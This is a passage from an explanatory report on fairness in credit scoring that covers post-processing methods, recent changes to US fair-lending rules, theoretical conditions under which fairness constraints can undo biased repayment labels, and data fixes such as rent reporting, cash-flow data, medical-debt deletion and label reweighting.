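The method of Hardt and colleagues cost the most and widened the gap it is meant to close. Small samples are a likely reason. The method equalizes error rates only in the data the lender uses to set the cutoffs, and young applicants made up between 2% and 20% of each data set. In the German data, each run used 120 people to set the cutoffs. About 23 of them were under 25, and perhaps seven of those were bad payers, so the resulting cutoff can easily fail to equalize error rates among new applicants.

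Kozodoi and colleagues' measure of the gap may also distort the comparison. They add the difference in approval rates among repayers to the difference among defaulters, then take the absolute value. If a lender approves fewer of a group's repayers but more of its defaulters, the two differences cancel and the gap looks small. Noisy files can produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of thin files.

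Platt scaling roughly doubled the error-rate gap, as the conflict between calibration and balance would suggest.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that, at the best trade-offs any of the methods reached, a lender could bring the gap between groups below 0.2 for about 5% of its profit, while closing it completely cost more than 35%. These figures assume that every lender earns about 27% on a repaid loan. Of the three kinds of post-processing, they rate reject-option classification the most suitable, because it beat the method of Hardt and colleagues on every measure and Platt scaling left far larger gaps. Adding any kind of post-processing to an existing scorecard is also easier than adopting a model with fairness built in, which may need a regulator's approval.

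*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) reports better results for post-processing. It uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of loans defaulted within a year. Its neural network approved the disadvantaged group at 0.58 times the rate of everyone else. Reject-option classification raised that ratio to 0.81, just above the 0.80 that auditors often use as a minimum, and cut the gap in approval rates among repayers by about 45%, with a modest reported loss of calibration. Reweighing a simpler model did slightly better, raising its ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 while its AUC fell from 0.734 to 0.723.

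These results deserve little weight. The study guessed who belonged to the disadvantaged group from their surnames and postal areas. It describes this guess as used only for auditing and correcting the models, but also lists it among the variables in the fitted logistic model, with a large effect on predicted default. Some of the numbers also contradict each other. For the simpler model, a gap of 5.7 points between the groups' approval rates and a ratio of 0.67 together imply that it approved only about 17% of one group and 12% of the other. Since 85% of applicants repay, a model that rejected so many could be right about at most a third of all applicants, but the reported accuracy is 78.5%.

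Both studies measure fairness against recorded repayment. They can show the losses from post-processing and whether it makes decisions fairer by that measure. They can't show whether, when the records are biased, it brings decisions closer to those that accurate records would support. Testing that would require a loan data set with both recorded and corrected repayment labels.

### What American law allows

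A lender that sets a different cutoff for each race decides applications partly by race. This is called disparate treatment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits it. The CFPB published the latest version of the law's main regulation, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, 2026. Under its official commentary, age is the only protected trait that a scoring system may use as a variable, and it may not count against elderly applicants. Even the age groups that Kozodoi and colleagues used could raise legal problems, because an easier cutoff for people under 25 means a harder one for everyone older.

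The commentary also prohibits lenders from using neutral-looking criteria as proxies to help or hurt people with a protected trait. Setting lower cutoffs in certain ZIP codes to benefit Black applicants would probably violate this rule. Outside mortgage lending, most lenders also have no data on race.

The law makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to people who could not otherwise get it. Until this year, a for-profit lender could limit such a program to members of a particular race or sex, but the new rule forbids that. The requirements for programs run by nonprofits or authorized by law have not changed, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an article by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule.

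The CFPB's second change matters more for biased records. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has said that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not include the "effects test" for disparate impact. Under that test, which the regulation had recognized since the 1970s, a practice could be illegal if it hurt a protected group more than others, even if the lender intended no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not meet as well in a less harmful way. The effects test was the part of the regulation that best fitted target bias, which is rarely intentional.

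The CFPB argues mainly that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the references to an action's effects found in laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims. It also worries that lenders who fear these claims will start to consider race when they design their policies, which the Act forbids. Opponents reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, wording that also appeared in an employment case in which the Supreme Court accepted such claims. A 1976 Senate report on the Act cites that case as a guide. Opponents sent most of the roughly 64,500 comments that the CFPB received. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

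The CFPB's worry has some basis, because group cutoffs are the most direct way to equalize results. But a lender can reduce disparate impact without them, for instance by choosing the least harmful of several equally accurate models, as in the search by Coston and colleagues. Under the CFPB's current reading, the Act gives lenders no reason to look for such a model.

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages because the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers have to rely on state law, which NCLC describes as strong in states such as California, Massachusetts and New York. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring cases. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact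 claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27. They did not ask the court to block the rule while the case continues, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Both sides have asked for a decision without a trial, and their written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027, so a ruling this year is very unlikely. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will reach the Supreme Court.

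The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. The suit challenges the changes on disparate impact, special purpose programs and the discouragement of applicants, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers help represent the plaintiffs. In the meantime, lenders are subject to the new rule. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act, but would have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the Act.

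## When fairness constraints can undo biased labels

In the worked example of two identical groups, equal opportunity restored the lender's correct decisions when false delinquencies fell evenly on B's repayers, but moved the lender away from correct decisions when all the false entries were in the low band. Theorists have worked out general conditions for both results and mostly agree on the mathematics, so the dispute over credit is about which kind of error the files contain.

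### Random errors among repayers

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study a decision maker, such as a lender, that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on its training data. Group A's records are correct, but every repayer in group B has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of a false delinquency on file. The paper shows that if the lender must also satisfy equal opportunity on these faulty records, it will, under certain conditions, find the rule that is best for the true outcomes, even without knowing $\varepsilon$.

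The proof assumes that the best possible rule approves the same share of each group, and that each person's true outcome contradicts that rule with the same probability $\eta < 1/2$. Both groups then have the same true repayment rate, and the best rule satisfies equal opportunity. The rule may use the features differently in each group. If it used them the same way in both, the lender could learn it from group A.

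Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the best rule approves 800 of them, and $\eta$ is 10%. In each group, 720 of the approved people and 20 of the rejected ones would repay. Suppose also that half of B's repayers are falsely recorded as delinquent. Among the 800 people in B whom the lender should approve, the records then show 360 repayers and 440 delinquents.

| Rule | Mistakes according to the records | True mistakes | Equal opportunity on the records |
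|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for both groups | 550 | 200 | Met |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 470 | 840 | Violated |
| Approve everyone | 890 | 520 | Met |
| Reject everyone | 1,110 | 1,480 | Met |

Without a constraint, the lender rejects everyone in B, because that rule has the fewest recorded mistakes. Equal opportunity excludes that rule, and the best rule has the fewest recorded mistakes among those that remain. The best rule meets the constraint because random errors mislabel the same fraction of repayers among approved applicants as among rejected ones. B has 370 recorded repayers instead of 740, but the best rule approves 360 of them, or 97%, the same share as in A.

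The general proof works the same way. Blum and Stangl start with any pair of rules, one per group, that satisfies equal opportunity on the records. They show that the lender can adjust the pair, without adding recorded mistakes, until it differs from the best rule in only one direction (too many approvals or too many rejections) and by the same amount in both groups. The number of recorded mistakes then changes linearly with the size of that difference, so the minimum must lie at one end of the range. The only candidates are therefore the best rule, approving everyone and rejecting everyone.

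The best rule beats the other two if the errors are not too common. Let $b$ be B's share of the population. If the records contain false delinquencies but lack nobody, the condition is

$$(1-\eta)(1-b\varepsilon)>\tfrac12.$$

The method works only if more than half of the people whom the best rule approves, across both groups, still have a good record. In the example, up to 89% of B's repayers could have a false delinquency before the method failed.

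The theorem also allows for people who are missing from the data. If a share $\beta_+$ of B's repayers and a share $\beta_-$ of B's defaulters remain, the conditions are

$$(1-b)(1-2\eta)+b\left[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\varepsilon)-\eta\beta_-\right]>0,$$
$$(1-b)(1-2\eta)+b\left[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2\varepsilon)\right]>0.$$

The first inequality rules out "reject everyone" as the selected classifier, and the second rules out "approve everyone". If B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below one third, both hold no matter how many people are missing or how many repayers have false entries, as long as it is not all of them.

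Counting all mistakes equally describes lending poorly, because a default costs a lender several times what a repaid loan earns. If a lender needs a share $\tau$ of its borrowers to repay, the same reasoning applies with $\tau$ in place of one half, and the condition becomes much stricter. In the earlier example of two identical groups, 94% of the high band repays and the lender needs 90%, so $b\varepsilon$ has to stay below 4.4%. With groups of equal size, equal opportunity can undo the label bias only if at most 8.75% of B's repayers are falsely recorded as delinquent. If B made up an eighth of the applicants, the limit would be 35%.

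### Why the other criteria behave differently

Equalized odds fails even when the label errors are random. In the example with 1,000 people per group, the best rule approves 80 of A's 260 recorded delinquents, or 31%. It approves 440 of B's 630, or 70%, because 360 of them are repayers with a false entry. Because these rates differ, the best rule violates equalized odds, and the lender has to use a worse one.

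If B's repayers are missing from the data at random, rather than mislabeled, equalized odds works under the same condition as equal opportunity, because losing them doesn't change the approval rate among repayers or among defaulters.

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity fails in all their settings. In their counterexample, half of each group repays and a rule can predict repayment perfectly, but the data set is missing half of group B's repayers. The best rule then approves half of the people recorded in group A but only a third of those recorded in B. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so the lender would have to approve defaulters in B or reject repayers in A.

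This failure occurs when parity is checked on a sample that is missing people. A false delinquency changes someone's label but not whether the rule approves them, so random label errors don't affect approval rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives the exact condition under which a parity constraint recovers the best rule. When no one is missing from the records, this condition reduces to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl's conclusion about parity is therefore right for missing repayers but too negative for random label errors. A lender can also check parity on its list of everyone who applied, instead of on the borrowers whose outcomes it knows.

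Blum and Stangl also consider giving B's recorded repayers extra weight until B's odds of repayment match A's. In the example, each would count 4.8 times. This works if random label errors are the only bias in the data. It can fail if the data also lack some of B's defaulters, because B's overall repayment rate may then look the same as A's and the weights will have no effect.

### How far recovery extends

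Sharma and Deshpande explain the result through cutoffs. Random errors multiply the apparent repayment chance of everyone in B by $1-\varepsilon$, so they don't change how people within B rank. The most accurate rule under equal opportunity is then a cutoff for each group, as in the method of Hardt and colleagues, and the lender only has to place the cutoffs correctly. In Blum and Stangl's model, the cutoffs don't have to be exact, because everyone's true chance of repaying is either $\eta$ or $1-\eta$, and any cutoff between the two gives the same decisions.

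Suppose, more realistically, that two identical groups of equal size, A and B, have applicants at every level of risk. The lender breaks even at a 90% chance of repayment, and 5% of the people in B who repay are wrongly recorded as delinquent. A lender that judges the groups separately approves people in A whose true chance of repayment is at least 90%, but requires at least 94.7% in B. Under equal opportunity, the cutoff is 92.3% for both groups. The lender then turns away profitable borrowers in each group, those whose chance of repayment is between 90% and 92.3%.

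Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and they relax some of the assumptions. Some people's outcomes may be harder to predict than others', as long as the chance of an unexpected outcome stays under a fixed limit below one half. For any population distribution, recovery still works on the clear cases if the lender is allowed to set uncertain cases aside, for example by passing them to a loan officer, and if the best rule that does so satisfies equal opportunity on the remaining cases. If the lender can use only certain kinds of model, the best of them must remain the best after small changes to the data. With label errors alone, $b\varepsilon$ can be no larger than the largest change under which that model remains the best.

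They also let the bias repeat, as when each model's decisions shape the data for the next model. If B is half of the population, $\eta$ is 10%, and each round loses up to a tenth of B's remaining defaulters, recovery becomes impossible within nine rounds.

### When the lender's past choices decide who is in the data

Equal opportunity can mislead a lender even if every label is correct. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study a lender that adjusts its cutoffs using past borrowers and then uses them for all applicants.

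Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants who would repay, 50 with a high score and 50 with a low one. In the past, the lender approved all 100 in A but only 60 in B: the 50 with high scores and 10 with low scores. It now wants to lend only to people with high scores. Among past borrowers who repaid, this rule would approve 50 of 100 in A and 50 of 60 in B, so it appears to favor B. If lending to people with low scores loses money, the cheapest way to equalize these rates is to turn away 20 of B's high scorers. The lender then approves 50% of the applicants in A who would repay and 30% of those in B, whereas without the adjustment it would have approved 50% in both groups.

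Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The old lender took chances on A's weaker applicants and not on B's, so B's borrowers look better on paper than B's applicants. Let $F_g(c)$ be the share of group $g$'s repayers who score below the cutoff $c$, and let $\Delta_g$ be that share among past borrowers minus the share among all applicants. If the cutoffs $c_A$ and $c_B$ equalize approvals among past borrowers who repaid, the remaining gap among all applicants who would repay is

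$$\Delta_A(c_A)-\Delta_B(c_B).$$

They prove that the gap left by the adjustment never favors B when past screening made A's borrowers look weaker than A's applicants and B's borrowers look stronger than B's applicants. Harsher standards for B can produce this pattern. The same result can hold over a range of cutoffs if screening made both groups' borrowers look stronger than their applicants, but B's more so.

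In a simulated loan market, the disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more late payments. The lender's score was correct, and past approvals depended only on recorded features. But any adjusted rule that approved between 58% and 95% of past repayers in each group was unfair to the disadvantaged group when measured across all applicants.

Their real data come from police stops in New York. They trained a model to choose whom to stop and search for weapons, and set its cutoffs so that it targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group among those the police had stopped. They estimate that, among innocent people in the whole city, it would target 11% of non-Hispanic White people, 14% to 15% of Black people and 20% of White Hispanic people. The estimate assumes that the people police stop resemble everyone else of the same racial group in the same precinct.

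A lender with records of all its applications can correct for this by reweighting, as in reject inference. In the example, each of B's 10 low-scoring borrowers would count as five applicants, and the false advantage would disappear. The correction works only if the lender based past approvals entirely on information in the records.

If past lending decisions depended on information missing from applicants' files, bias against a group can lead a model to favor that group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) challenges the belief that a model trained on biased decisions must inherit the bias. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants with identical files, but a loan officer can tell from conversation that 40 in each group have a 95% chance of repaying, 30 have an 80% chance and 30 have a 50% chance. The officer approves the best 70 in A but, out of prejudice, only the best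 40 in B. The approved borrowers repay at rates of 89% in A and 95% in B, so a model trained on them rates B as safer, although the true rate is 77% in both groups. The model would favor B less if the officer had been less harsh toward B.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and it depends on which label the model is trained to predict. If the label is the officer's approvals, as it is for models trained on public mortgage data, the model copies the officer's prejudice. Bias reversal is compatible with residual unfairness because it concerns how a model estimates risk, while residual unfairness concerns how a lender adjusts cutoffs for a score that is already right.

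### What an audit can miss

If a lender tests its adjusted rule on the same records, the rule will pass. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes this as a false impression of fairness. It includes a theorem that equalized odds on faulty labels also equalizes true approval rates among repayers if the error rates are the same in every group, but under target bias they differ by definition.

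Small errors in repayment records can reverse an audit's finding. Suppose an auditor finds that a lender approves 80% of recorded repayers in A and 83% in B (664 of 800), and concludes that B has a slight advantage. If another 40 people in B (4% of 1,000 files) would have repaid but have a false delinquency, and the lender rejected all of them, the true approval rate for repayers in B is 664 of 840, or 79%, which is lower than A's.

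*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* develops this kind of check into a method for criminal justice risk scores, where re-arrest is used as a proxy for reoffending. The analyst varies the assumed rate of label errors and checks whether the conclusion about fairness still holds. Even small biases in the labels can put that conclusion in doubt.

### The simulated bank

Baumann's simulation, in which clerks give men more leeway on deadlines than they give equally creditworthy women, seems to contradict Blum and Stangl. Only equal approval rates and hiding gender from the model removed the resulting unfairness to women. Equal opportunity failed, as did every other correction that uses recorded repayment.

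Who gets a false label explains the apparent contradiction. The clerks' favoritism lowers every woman's recorded ability to repay by about the same amount, so the women who lose their good record are mostly those who were only just able to repay. The women who keep it are stronger borrowers on average, so a lender approves a larger share of them than of all women who would repay. If the bank equalizes approval rates between men and women recorded as repaying, it therefore still approves too few of the women who would repay. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for men and women regardless of repayment. Because the favoritism hardly changes how women rank against each other, the bank then approves roughly the right women.

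The table shows whether each constraint leads to the best decisions when the groups are truly alike and the errors are not too common.

| Fault in B's records | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False delinquencies fall on repayers at random | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repayers are missing at random | Yes | Yes | Only if checked on all applicants |
| False delinquencies fall on marginal repayers | No | No | Yes, if the ranking within B survives |

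Baumann and colleagues caution that parity succeeded only because the shift was uniform. They ran a second version in which clerks were strict with women on low salaries and lenient with women on high ones. Parity still equalized approval rates but did little to improve the other fairness measures, probably because the errors had changed the ranking among women. Hiding gender still worked because salary and neighborhood were unrelated to gender in the simulation, but they may be related to it in real credit files.

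When the gap between men and women was real, parity lowered the model's accuracy and widened other gaps. The bank cannot tell from its records whether the gap is real, so it would have to choose or reject parity without knowing.

### Experiments with planted errors

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much harm uncorrected label errors do. They took seven data sets, including the German credit data, and either removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training portion or changed some of its good labels to bad. They then tested the models on unaltered data. The table gives results for the simplest model, averaged over 10 runs. Each gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates (or the equivalent) among people with good outcomes, in percentage points.

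| Data set and groups | How well other features reveal the group (AUC) | Gap, no damage | Gap, whole group removed | Gap, 20% of good labels flipped | Gap, all good labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| German credit, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS), by race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

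Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data seldom changed the gap much, contrary to a common belief that more data on a group leads to fairer treatment. Label errors did far more harm. When a fifth of the good labels were flipped, models trained without the disadvantaged group were usually at least as fair as those trained with it.

The harm also depended on proxies, meaning features that reveal group membership. Wrong labels for one group can lower approvals for that group alone only if the model's features identify its members. Where proxies were weak, the errors also lowered approvals in the advantaged group, so the gap grew less. Removing the strongest proxies from the income data reduced the effect of the flipped labels on the gap, much as hiding gender did in Baumann's simulation.

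The credit results are shaky because the German test sets held about 100 people, of whom perhaps 19 were 25 or younger, and the increase was statistically significant only when the researchers flipped every good label. The "undamaged" labels are also the original ones, including any errors they already contained.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a set of measures that practitioners could use to detect each problem in advance. They treat it as a sign of label bias when a model separates good and bad outcomes less well in the disadvantaged group. This sign could be misleading for credit files, because thin but correct files also make a model less accurate.

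### Do credit data meet the conditions?

The case for using equal opportunity to correct biased labels is strongest if most false delinquencies come from clerical errors unrelated to how reliable a person is. The lender would not need to find the errors or estimate how many there are. The disadvantaged group is usually a minority, so the majority's more accurate records would have more influence on the result. If the group were an eighth of applicants and the other numbers matched the earlier example, the method could correct for enough errors to explain the whole Black–White calibration gap at a score of 650. The lender's predictions would also improve.

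But label errors in credit files are probably not random among repayers. New errors probably tend to fall on people whose scores older errors have already lowered, though nobody seems to have measured this. When errors follow that pattern, equal opportunity corrects only part of the bias or takes loans away from the group it should help. Errors tied to features such as a recent move also change the ranking within a group, and no group cutoff can restore the correct ranking.

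The assumption of equal true default rates fits credit data even less well, since most of the recorded gap between Black and White Americans is probably real. When true rates differ, the most accurate rule would generally violate equal opportunity even on perfect records. Enforcing equal opportunity might undo some errors, but it would also change decisions for reasons unrelated to errors, and the lender could not separate the two effects. People who think reliable borrowers deserve equal chances in every group may still want the constraint for fairness, but not as a way to correct the data. Men and women have more similar true default rates, but their scores hardly differ, so there is little recorded gap to correct.

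We have no good estimate of how large the label errors are for each race. Using a fairness constraint to recover from biased labels requires only an upper limit on the errors, which is its main advantage over methods that need exact error rates. But choosing the right constraint also requires knowing the pattern of errors, because equal opportunity and demographic parity work under different patterns. A lender that had checked enough files to learn the pattern could correct the errors directly.

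The skeptics' best argument is that one of their conditions always holds, because every lender's repayment data leave out the people it turned away. If the lender was stricter with one group, an adjustment fitted to its borrowers can repeat the old unfairness and still pass an audit. Blum and Stangl's method can handle this gap only if people with the same outcome are missing at random, and lenders do not reject people at random. For race, American lenders also cannot use the method in the form that Sharma and Deshpande analyze, because the rule it recovers has a separate cutoff for each group.

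## Changing the records, the target or the inputs

Correcting the two errors on Ana's file would get her the car loan without changing her lender's cutoff. Repairs like this apply the same rule to everyone, so American lenders can use them even though the law forbids a separate cutoff for each race. A lender or bureau can change the records in the file, the outcome a model predicts, the labels that record that outcome, or the features the model uses.

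### Adding rent payments

Until recently, rent and phone bills usually appeared in a credit file only when a collector reported an unpaid debt. Since the mid-2010s, FICO and VantageScore have offered scores that count regular rent payments, though many lenders still use older scores. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026) cites a survey in which 13% of American renters said their rent was reported to a credit bureau in 2025.

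Some services use full-file reporting, which includes both on-time and late payments. Others use positive-only reporting, which includes only on-time payments.

Toh used a 2024 Federal Reserve survey to estimate how many renters positive-only and full-file rent reporting could each affect. About 43% of renters had a low score or none and had not fallen behind on rent, so either kind of reporting could help them considerably. Another 17% had a low score or none and had fallen behind. They could gain a little from positive-only reporting and might lose from full-file reporting. Among renters who had trouble getting mainstream credit, the shares were 48% and 31%. The survey has no credit files, so Toh relied on people's own descriptions of their scores. Some of the low scores must come from long files with many missed payments, and rent data would barely change those scores.

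The Urban Institute, a research organization, ran a randomized trial of positive-only reporting. It recruited renters in 2021 and 2022 and compared those whose rent was on file with those who had not started reporting, according to NLIHC, a housing advocacy group. Reporting made renters more likely to have a VantageScore and more likely to score at least 601, the start of the "near prime" range. It raised the scores of renters who already had one by 12 points, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Reporting Helps Renters Build Credit Faster*. A gain of that size would take Ana from 598 to 610, still short of her lender's cutoff. Renters usually pay about $5 a month for reporting, according to the same article.

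Reporting only good payments can raise credit scores without making them more accurate. VantageScore simulated this kind of reporting for renters who had no credit file. Their average score was 654, and 99.7% scored 620 or above, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Millions More Would Be Mortgage-Ready If Their Rental Payments Were Reported*. Almost all of them reached 620 because the simulation added only good payments. In Toh's data, 28% of renters with low or missing scores had fallen behind on rent.

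Leaving out late payments also hurts reliable tenants. Suppose that 72 of 100 renters always pay on time and 10% of this group would default on a loan, while the other 28 sometimes pay late and 40% of them would default. With full-file data, a lender can approve the 72 and expect a default rate of 10%. If positive-only data make all 100 look alike, the expected rate is 18.4%, and a lender that accepts at most 15% will approve nobody. Real positive-only files are more informative than this, because a tenant who pays late has gaps in the record, but a landlord could also infer late payments from those gaps.

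The case against full-file reporting is mostly about housing. In September 2020, about one in four Black and Asian renters and one in five Latino renters were behind on rent, compared with one in nine White renters, according to NCLC's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022). Landlords screen applicants with credit reports, so a late rent payment reported for lenders' use could keep a family from renting its next apartment. NCLC therefore supports reporting only positive rent data, and only for tenants who choose it. This policy seems safer for tenants, but it gives lenders weaker evidence.

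### Adding bank-account data

Cash-flow data record the money going in and out of someone's bank account. They would show a lender Ana's salary and her rent payments.

The research group FinRegLab built credit models with and without cash-flow data and checked their predictions against the outcomes of accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. In its *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a machine-learning model that combined bureau and cash-flow data predicted best for every subgroup and approved the most people in most subgroups at most levels of risk. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) reports that the models also approved fewer people who later defaulted, and that this improvement was especially large and consistent among people with low to moderate incomes.

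This is better evidence than a rise in scores, because it compares predictions with actual repayment. However, the machine-learning model that used only bureau data generally came second, so part of the gain probably comes from the method rather than the new data. The study followed borrowers for only 12 months and had little data on people with thin or no credit files, who have the most to gain. Like most such studies, it also lacks repayment outcomes for rejected applicants.

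### Deleting medical debt and old defaults

The bureaus deleted medical collections under $500 in the spring of 2023. The CFPB finalized a rule in January 2025 to remove the rest, but a federal court struck it down that July.

Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people whose medical debts were just under the $500 cutoff for deletion with people whose debts were just over it. The two groups had been alike until then. The deletion cut the number of medical collections per person by 61%, but over the next two years the researchers found no improvement in credit scores, card limits, repayment or payday borrowing. In the first year, they could rule out an average credit score gain of more than 5.5 points.

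A simpler comparison gives a much more favorable result. Among people with medical debt on file in August 2022, the average VantageScore rose from 585 to 615 in a year, according to LAist's *As some medical debt disappears from Americans' credit reports, scores are rising*. But VantageScore stopped counting medical collections in January 2023, before the bureaus deleted the small ones, and scores often recover after a bad year anyway. The comparison at $500 accounts for that recovery much better. It also covers card limits and payday loans, which matters because the deletion could not have changed a VantageScore directly.

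To find out why, Duarte and colleagues trained a model on credit files from 2019, with 48 features, to predict serious delinquency on loans over the next two years. Removing all the medical features left its accuracy essentially unchanged. Removing just the debts under $500 changed the predicted risk of about 10% of people by more than 2 percentage points, but the increases and decreases followed no pattern, and removing a column of random numbers had much the same effect. The people affected tended to have low incomes and short credit files. For them, medical debt mostly adds noise, so deleting it makes scores a little less arbitrary without raising them on average.

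Deleting a record that does predict default can bring larger gains. Earlier studies found gains when bankruptcy flags dropped off American credit reports, as they do after some years, and Duarte and colleagues could rule out gains of that size for medical debt. But deletion doesn't lower anyone's risk of default. Suppose 20% of people with an old default on file will default again, compared with 5% of people with a clean file. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 50 people in A and 200 in B have an old default. The lender approves anyone whose predicted default rate is under 10%.

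| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, old defaults on file | 96% | 83% |
| Repayers approved, old defaults deleted | 100% | 100% |
| Default rate at the same score after deletion | 5.8% | 8.0% |

Deletion closes the gap in approvals but creates one in calibration, because the lender now predicts the same default rate, 6.9%, for everyone. If the lender sets interest rates by risk, people with clean records pay more interest, including the 800 people in B who have never defaulted. If the lender could accept a default rate of at most 6%, it would lend to none of the 2,000 people.

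Deleting a record affects access to credit most when the record helps predict repayment, which is also when deletion reduces accuracy most. Deletion is easiest to defend for entries like medical bills, where it seems to change little.

### Predicting a loan's own outcome or its profit

A lender with good repayment records can train its model on its own loans. It then doesn't have to assume that an unpaid phone bill predicts a missed car payment equally well in every group. But it will have fewer examples, and they will include only people it approved, unless it also makes some experimental loans to applicants it would normally reject.

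Even a loan's own outcome can be a poor target if the lender measures it too early. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British high-cost lender whose loan examiners could only approve or decline applications. The lender judged its examiners by short-run defaults. It assigned first-time applicants by blind rotation to examiners of their own nationality, so whether an applicant got a strict or lenient examiner was largely luck.

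Because applicants were assigned to examiners by chance, the researchers could measure how profitable the borderline applicants were. Suppose a strict examiner approves 60 of 100 applicants, a lenient one approves 70 of 100 similar applicants, and the lenient examiner's loans earn £3,000 more in total. The ten borderline applicants are then worth £300 each on average. If examiners treat groups alike, borderline applicants from each group should be equally profitable.

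Over all later cash flows, borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more than borderline native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Older applicants earned £347 more than younger ones, and there was no significant difference between men and women. When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test with short-run default, they found no bias. Immigrant and older applicants were more likely to default early than others who were just as profitable in the long run, so an examiner who tried to avoid early defaults turned away profitable customers.

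The researchers also trained a model to predict long-run profit. They estimate that using it would remove the bias and earn the lender about 61% more per applicant on borderline decisions and 21% more across all applicants.

This is strong evidence that the choice of outcome changes who looks risky, since the applicants and their payments are the same in both tests. But it comes from one lender in one country. The problem may not be as large in American scores, though they share its cause, a label that ignores whether a borrower later catches up. Long-run profit is also a flawed target. At a high-cost lender, a customer who keeps borrowing at high interest is very profitable, but another loan may not be good for that person.

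### Correcting the labels

If the target is right but some labels are wrong, a modeler can try to undo the errors. Much of the work on this starts from Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion, and that whoever assigned the recorded labels stayed as close to the truth as possible while introducing some fixed amount of bias. With demographic parity as the criterion, their algorithm treats the bias as a single multiplier on the odds of repayment for everyone in the group:

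$$\frac{P(Y^*=1\mid x)}{P(Y^*=0\mid x)}=e^{\lambda}\,\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}.$$

The modeler doesn't know $\lambda$, so the algorithm searches for it. It trains a model and, if the group's approval rate is too low, gives the group's recorded repayers more weight and its recorded delinquents less, then trains again. It repeats this until the gap closes. The labels stay the same, which the authors consider legally safer than training on altered records.

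In the earlier example, the two groups are identical, but a tenth of B's repayers have a false delinquency. With this method, raising B's repayment rate from the recorded 72% to A's 80% takes a multiplier of about 1.7. The estimated default rate in B's high band then falls from 15.3% to 9.7%, so a lender that needs less than 10% makes the right decision, though the estimate is still well above the true 5.9%. In the low band, the estimate falls from 55% to 42%, which is further from the true 50%. A single multiplier cannot correct both bands, because random false entries distort the odds more among safe borrowers than among risky ones.

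The larger problem is that the method assumes the groups truly repay at the same rate. If B's 80 extra delinquencies were real, the algorithm would choose the same multiplier, and the lender would approve a band in which 15.3% of people default. Much of the recorded gap between Black and White Americans is probably real, so the method would treat real defaults as errors.

The tests on real data cannot settle this. On the German credit data, reweighting cut the gap in approval rates between age groups from 7.7 points to 1.4, while the error rate rose only from 24.85% to 25.15%. Those figures imply a test set of about 330 people, so the increase is one more misclassified applicant. The test labels may also contain the bias that the method is meant to remove. Jiang and Nachum knew the true labels in only one experiment, on images of handwritten digits, where they changed a fifth of the training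 labels to "2". Reweighting raised accuracy from 88.2% to 96.2%, compared with 97.9% when training on the true labels. But they gave the algorithm the true share of 2s, and to do the same a lender would have to know a group's true repayment rate.

Another approach is to discard examples whose label contradicts a model's confident prediction, as automatic cleaning tools often do. Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, applied this to 1.34 million loans from Lending Club, discarding defaults that a model had given a probability below 0.15. This removed 2.40% of the defaults among borrowers earning over $100,000, 0.99% among those earning $50,000 to $100,000, and 0.38% among those earning under $50,000.

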